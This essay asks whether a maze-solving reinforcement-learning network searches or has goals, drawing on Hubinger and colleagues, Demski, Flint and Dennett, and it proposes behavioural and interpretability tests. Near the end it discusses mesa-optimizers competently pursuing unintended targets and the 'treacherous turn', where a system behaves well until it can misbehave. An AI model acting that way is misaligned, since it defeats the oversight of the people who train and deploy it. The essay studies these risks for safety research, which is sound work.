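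Hubinger and colleagues restrict the word "optimizer" to systems that select among options. This excludes thermostats and also plants, which Demski describes as very complex thermostats that achieve complicated results with no apparent target written down anywhere. A guided missile may keep a simple model of where its target is, yet steer by a formula without comparing any options. A chess program controls the game, because it cannot take a move back, and between moves it also selects among many positions that it has evaluated separately.

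The mouse is a controller in this sense, and the open question is whether any selection goes on inside it. Demski tries several ways to separate selection from control and finds problems with each. Good feedback doesn't define selection, since some selection algorithms work with noisy feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. A more promising test is whether earlier choices affect later ones. But a gambler choosing among slot machines with fixed odds faces a control problem, even though no pull changes the next, because each pull wins or loses real money. Demski's best attempt is to call a process selection if only the end result matters, and control if every result along the way matters. This test classes evolution as control, though he is sure it is selection. He suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two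 kinds of system.

The penalty for a failed attempt explains much of the difference between search and control. According to Demski, a search turns into pure control as the penalty for evaluating an option goes to infinity. In the maze game the penalty is small. With the discount factor that Langosco and colleagues used, twenty wasted moves lower the reward for reaching the cheese by about 2 percent, and the mouse can still try the other branches afterwards. A mouse that remembered its failures could therefore walk through the maze much as a selection process works through its candidates. If a door closed behind it at every fork, it could not go back to try another branch, and the same walk would be pure control.

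### Searching a drawing and searching a maze

Some researchers classify search by whether the alternatives are in a model or in the world. The procedure can be nearly the same in both cases. To search a maze depth-first, a person can trace each corridor to its end on a drawing, back up and take the next one. A mouse with a good memory can walk the same corridors in the same order.

One objection to this division is that a drawing is also a thing in the world, so searching on a drawing and searching by walking differ only in where they store information. That seems right about the procedure, but where the information is stored still matters in practice. Unlike the mouse, the pencil can go back through a one-way door. A drawing also works for any target, so the effort of making it is spread over many searches. The walking mouse needs no drawing, so a mistake in one can't mislead it. These differences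 in effort and reliability give no reason to deny that the walking mouse is searching.

Research on agents that interleave planning and moving allows that local steps can count as search. Korf presented Real-Time A* as an algorithm for searching when an agent must execute its actions and cannot just simulate them. Koenig (1996), in *Agent-Centered Search*, uses the term "search-in-memory" for the search an agent does before it commits to its next action, which allows for search outside memory. Because the agent gathers information by acting, it needs to plan only for the situations that its actions produce.

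### Systems that converge on a target

Optimization can also be defined without mentioning search. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) calls a system optimizing if it tends to move from a broad set of starting states, its basin of attraction, into a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. For example, a program that approaches the square root of two by small corrections still reaches it if someone overwrites its current estimate partway through. Billiard balls do not qualify, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. The bottle cap does not qualify either, because a water molecule outside the bottle does not go back in.

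A network and a maze together can be an optimizing system, since they form a loop whose state changes over time, whereas a network that recognises faces in a single pass is not one. In the seven-square corridor with a trap, one square holds the cheese, two lead to it, and the other four either lead into the trap or belong to it. Flint's definition allows the target to be several states that the system visits in turn, so the corridor and its mouse form an optimizing system for the trap as much as for the cheese.

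A mouse that moves at random also qualifies if it has unlimited time. From every square, it reaches the cheese with probability 1, even if it is displaced on the way, and the episode ends there. Flint suggests adding a time limit to the definition because every real system eventually runs out of power. The limit also helps here, because a random mouse rarely finds distant cheese within 500 steps.

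Three further measures distinguish the mouse from a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley. Robustness is the range and size of disturbances the system can absorb. Duality is how clearly the system divides into an optimizer and what it optimizes. Retargetability is whether a tiny change can make the system converge on a different target. No tiny change makes the ball roll to a different place. In the maze network, overwriting one number in every forward pass often sent the mouse somewhere else, though mostly to places near its usual route.

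### Which systems search

The definitions of search disagree mostly about where it has to happen. Wherever it happens, the system tries or represents alternatives, scores them, and uses the scores to decide what to try next. In internal search, the system generates and compares candidate actions or plans before it acts. In search by acting, it tries possibilities in the environment and uses the results to choose the next one.

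| System | Alternatives | Scores | Effect on what comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop of water running downhill | None | None | None |
| Deterministic memoryless mouse, only its position changes | None that it can try and reject | None that last | None |
| Mouse that moves at random | Branches it enters by chance | Only whether it has arrived | Ends the walk |
| Robot that counts visits on the floor | Neighbouring squares | Number of visits | Sends it to the least visited square |
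| Learning Real-Time A* | Neighbouring squares | Estimated distance to the target | Sends it where the estimate is lowest |
| Internal planner | Simulated sequences of moves | Predicted results | Changes which sequences it examines and which move it makes |

The clearest case is the deterministic mouse in a loop-free maze where only its position changes. It never escapes a dead end it has entered, so in every successful episode it walks directly to the goal. It therefore cannot search by acting, and any search it does must happen within a single forward pass of the network.

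The rule that sorts a list by swapping neighbours also supports this conclusion. It may need 28 swaps in a row, each depending on the one before, and it never undoes a swap. It carries out this long serial computation without trying out alternatives, so acting can add serial depth to what a network computes without adding search.

Sampling makes a small difference to whether an episode counts as search. A mouse that moves at random tries branches and leaves them, but it keeps no record of failed visits, so it is just as likely to enter the same branch the next time. Demski describes a filter as the most basic form of selection, one that accepts some candidates and rejects others without improving on them. The random mouse comes close to this, with the cheese as the filter. The maze network, which samples from strong preferences, lies between the random mouse and the deterministic one.

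A robot that counts its visits to each location learns from its attempts, but it isn't searching for anything in particular and would find a stone as readily as a piece of cheese. Learning Real-Time A* has all three parts of goal-directed search, and its scores estimate the distance to one target. A very shallow network can still carry out the whole search if the floor stores those scores.

It is then unclear what does the searching. The robot alone reacts to nearby numbers and contains no estimates, so it is not an optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, but the robot and floor together are one because they compare possibilities by an explicitly represented score. Flint thinks questions about which part does the optimizing often have no answer, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Either way, anyone who wants to know where such a robot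 is heading has to read the floor as well as the weights.

Flowing water can come close to search. A single drop stops in the first hollow it meets, but a steady stream fills the hollow until it spills over the lowest point of the rim. Learning Real-Time A* escapes a local minimum in a similar way. The water level is a stored quantity that changes where later water flows, although the stream presses on the whole rim at once rather than comparing possible exits. The three parts of a search come in degrees, so any strict border would run through cases like this one.

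### Where the target is

A system can search without a particular goal, as the visit-counting robot does. Whether a system can have a goal without searching depends on what it means to have a goal. A target can be present in a system in at least three ways.

The network may represent the goal while it runs. The maze network's cheese-tracking channels do this to some extent, since changing them can change where the mouse goes.

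Training may also have built the target into the weights. In Martin and colleagues' experiments, the goal never moved, and the agents learned which way to go from each patch of floor. No single number represented the goal. If someone moved the goal, an agent with fixed weights would still walk to the old place, and sending the agent elsewhere would require changing many weights. Flint similarly points out that changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require altering the genes in all its cells at once.

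Alternatively, the target may exist only in how the policy and environment fit together. For example, a robot that follows the right-hand wall reaches the cheese in every maze without loops. Nothing in the robot is about cheese, but it gets there because its path goes through every square.

The maze network seems to combine the first two kinds. It tracks the cheese, and it also tends toward the upper right when the picture contains no cheese. The dead ends where it sometimes settles may belong to the third kind, since no experiment has found anything in the network that represents them.

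One often cannot tell from behaviour alone which kind of target a system has. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that an optimizer actually uses from its behavioural objective, the one that its behaviour appears to serve. Almost anything, even a brick, has a behavioural objective, because one can define a score of 1 for whatever the thing does and 0 for everything else. They imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where all the doors are red. Its behaviour in training fits "reach a door" and "reach something red" equally well. The two objectives lead to different behaviour only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

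### "Too shallow to search, therefore no goal"

The limit on per-step depth suggests a quick argument that a network like the one in the maze cannot have a goal:

1. The network carries out about 17 layers of computation before each move.
2. Searching for a long route takes more than that.
3. So the network does not search.
4. A system has a goal only if it searches for something.
5. So the network has no goal.

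The step from the first two lines to the third has a gap, because it treats one pass as the whole computation. A shallow policy can search by acting if its environment keeps the results of failed attempts. The maze keeps only the mouse's position, so the objection is weak there, but it is much stronger for agents that can leave marks or write files. A search also need not cover the whole route. Chess programs look some moves ahead and then estimate how good the position is, and Learning Real-Time A* looks one move ahead. The maze network's seventeen layers might be enough to compare squares a few steps away, even if they are too few to trace a path of a hundred squares.

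The other gap is in line 4. Hubinger and colleagues assume for their purposes that search gives a system enough structure for a coherent objective, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Demski thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before they search internally.

Learning Real-Time A* gives a reason to agree with him. After enough attempts from the same starting square, the agent can stop updating its estimates and follow them as a fixed, memoryless policy. It then takes a shortest route from that square to the cheese without any trial and error. It would be odd to say that the agent had a goal while it was still making mistakes and lost the goal once it stopped making them. However, it can no longer find a new target by the same means unless it starts updating its estimates again.

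A weaker claim about depth may still hold. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a penalty on computing time makes training do more of the work in advance, so the network learns ready-made rules instead of a search. They also offer what they call a speculative conjecture that neither the shallowest nor the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained model that is itself an optimizer. The maze network is not the shallowest circuit for its task, so the conjecture would not apply to it even if it were proved.

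But they also argue that a model that can save and recall information, such as a recurrent network, has more time to finish a computation, which makes complex optimization easier. An environment that an agent can write to gives a memoryless network the same advantage, so a depth limit is weaker evidence about what such an agent can compute.

The distinction between goals and search matters for AI safety because the two bring different risks. Hubinger and colleagues worry about systems that competently pursue an unintended target. A mouse that walks straight past the cheese to the corner is a harmless example, and it does not need internal search to do this. Demski says that a controller without internal selection might be severely misaligned, but not through an explicitly planned treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it can get away with misbehaving. He adds that nobody yet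 understands such systems well enough to say this with confidence.

### Goals as predictions

The opposite mistake is to infer a goal whenever a policy reaches some state. Any deterministic memoryless policy that always reaches the cheese has a progress measure, the number of steps it has left, so it does "minimise" something. But saying so is no more informative than saying that a brick has an objective. Selected examples make this mistake easier, because someone who sees only the mazes where the mouse gets the cheese will conclude that it wants cheese.

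Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) offers a way to attribute goals that avoids most of these problems and requires neither search nor a represented target. It describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use the system's physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume the system will work as designed, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

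Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this last strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense. He thinks belief is objective, but that an observer can discern it only by adopting the strategy and seeing how well it works. For example, a chess computer will not take a knight because it "knows" that it would then lose its rook, and a thermostat turns off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough. The strategy even works for lightning, which an electrician told him always wants to find the best way to the ground but is sometimes tricked into taking second-best paths.

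The picture shows the whole maze, so the mouse ought to know where the cheese is and how to get there. Dennett's strategy therefore predicts that a mouse that wants the cheese will take the shortest route. This prediction fails when the mouse stands three squares from the cheese and heads for the corner. Dennett lets the observer start from perfect rationality and revise downward, so one could add a desire for the corner and say that cheese attracts the mouse less from far away. An account with two desires that fade with distance might predict the outcome as well as Mini and colleagues' regression does, but the desires would then play the same role as the regression's weights, and calling them desires would add little to the prediction.

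*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds the condition that the goal must unify behaviour in a way that the mechanism does not. An animal may seek food in many ways, in response to many sensations, and no single chemical or mechanical account covers just those cases. By contrast, one mechanism can account for everything a simple thermostat does. The mouse partly meets this condition, because its routes to the cheese through thousands of different mazes have little in common except where they end. But the network seems to produce those routes by adding up pushes in different directions, and similar pushes also take the mouse to the corner, so the goal of reaching the cheese unifies only some of its behaviour.

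Dennett also connects goals to disturbances. In a passage from *True Believers*, quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he describes patterns in human affairs that assert themselves vigorously, "absorbing physical perturbations and variations". Flint's definition centres on the same idea, which suggests that researchers should disturb an agent and see what it does.

### Tests that separate the accounts

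At least four accounts could explain why an agent keeps reaching some cheese. It may search internally for a route. It may react to the cheese by rules that it learned in training. It may follow a fixed habit that happens to end at the cheese, or it may search by acting and keep its results in marks. The accounts lead to different predictions:

| Test | Internal search | Learned reactions to the cheese | Fixed habit | Search by acting with marks |
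|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the cheese | Takes the best route to the new place | Goes there if the situation resembles training | Ignores the change | Follows outdated marks, then corrects them |
| Move the agent | Arrives from anywhere | Arrives from within the basin of the cheese | Ends wherever the habit leads | Arrives, perhaps after a detour |
| Erase the marks | No effect | No effect | No effect | Repeats failed attempts |
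| Close doors behind it | Arrives if it can see far enough ahead | Arrives if its first choices are right | Arrives if the habit never needs to turn back | Fails after the first wrong branch |

If someone moves the cheese in the middle of an episode, an agent with memory may keep following its old plan, but a memoryless network receives a new picture, as if the episode had started there. The arrows that Mini and colleagues drew for mazes with the cheese in unusual places therefore already show how the maze network would respond to moved cheese. When the cheese is nearby, the mouse reacts to it, and otherwise the mouse often follows its habit of going to the upper right, so the second and third accounts each fit part of the maze.

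A mouse that follows marks can be slow to respond when its goal moves, and the delay can be calculated. In the U-shaped maze, after one run of Learning Real-Time A*, the estimates on squares 1 to 7 are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. A second mouse has reached square 4 on its way to square 7 when someone moves the cheese to square 1. A planner that sees this walks back in three moves. A mouse that relies on the estimates and notices the cheese only on reaching it first walks on to square 7, finds nothing, and raises the estimates around it until the way back looks better. It needs 9 moves in all if every tie breaks toward the cheese, and 39 if every tie breaks away from it.

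Moving the agent is a weaker test of search than it seems, because a memoryless agent has no plan to disturb. After any push, it does what it would have done on that square anyway. The test shows the size of the cheese's basin of attraction, which is Flint's measure of robustness. Ruling out luck also requires comparing how long the agent and a random walker take to reach the cheese.

Erasing marks affects only an agent that uses them. Reid and colleagues did something similar to their slime moulds by covering the gel with slime in advance. In Procgen's maze there is nothing to erase, because the only record is the mouse's position.

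If the rules of the maze change so that doors close behind the agent, search by acting fails because the agent can't back out of mistakes. An internal planner can examine both branches before it moves, provided that its model of the maze includes the doors. If the picture doesn't show them and the network never encountered them in training, the planner may choose badly too. The same problem arises if an experimenter swaps the effects of "left" and "right", since a planner with a wrong model would walk the wrong way, as would a network that only reacts. The swap tests whether an agent can learn new rules during an episode, not whether it searches.

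Telling internal search from learned reactions is the hardest part. A table listing the right move for every possible picture would behave exactly like a perfect planner, but Hubinger and colleagues say such a table is never a mesa-optimizer. No real network could store such a table for the largest mazes, so success in thousands of unfamiliar mazes with deep dead ends would be good evidence of some general procedure, though that procedure need not be a search. For example, dead-end filling finds the route in every loop-free maze by removing squares, without proposing or scoring any routes.

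Behaviour cannot settle this, so researchers would have to look inside the network. If it compares branches, it should contain a value for the branch it is about to reject. Researchers would have to find that value, raise it while keeping the picture the same, and see whether the mouse takes that branch instead. They would also need to check that the value depends on where the branch leads, for instance by moving a wall far along it and seeing whether the value changes. Without this second check, they could mistake a number that only pushes the mouse to the left for the value of a branch.
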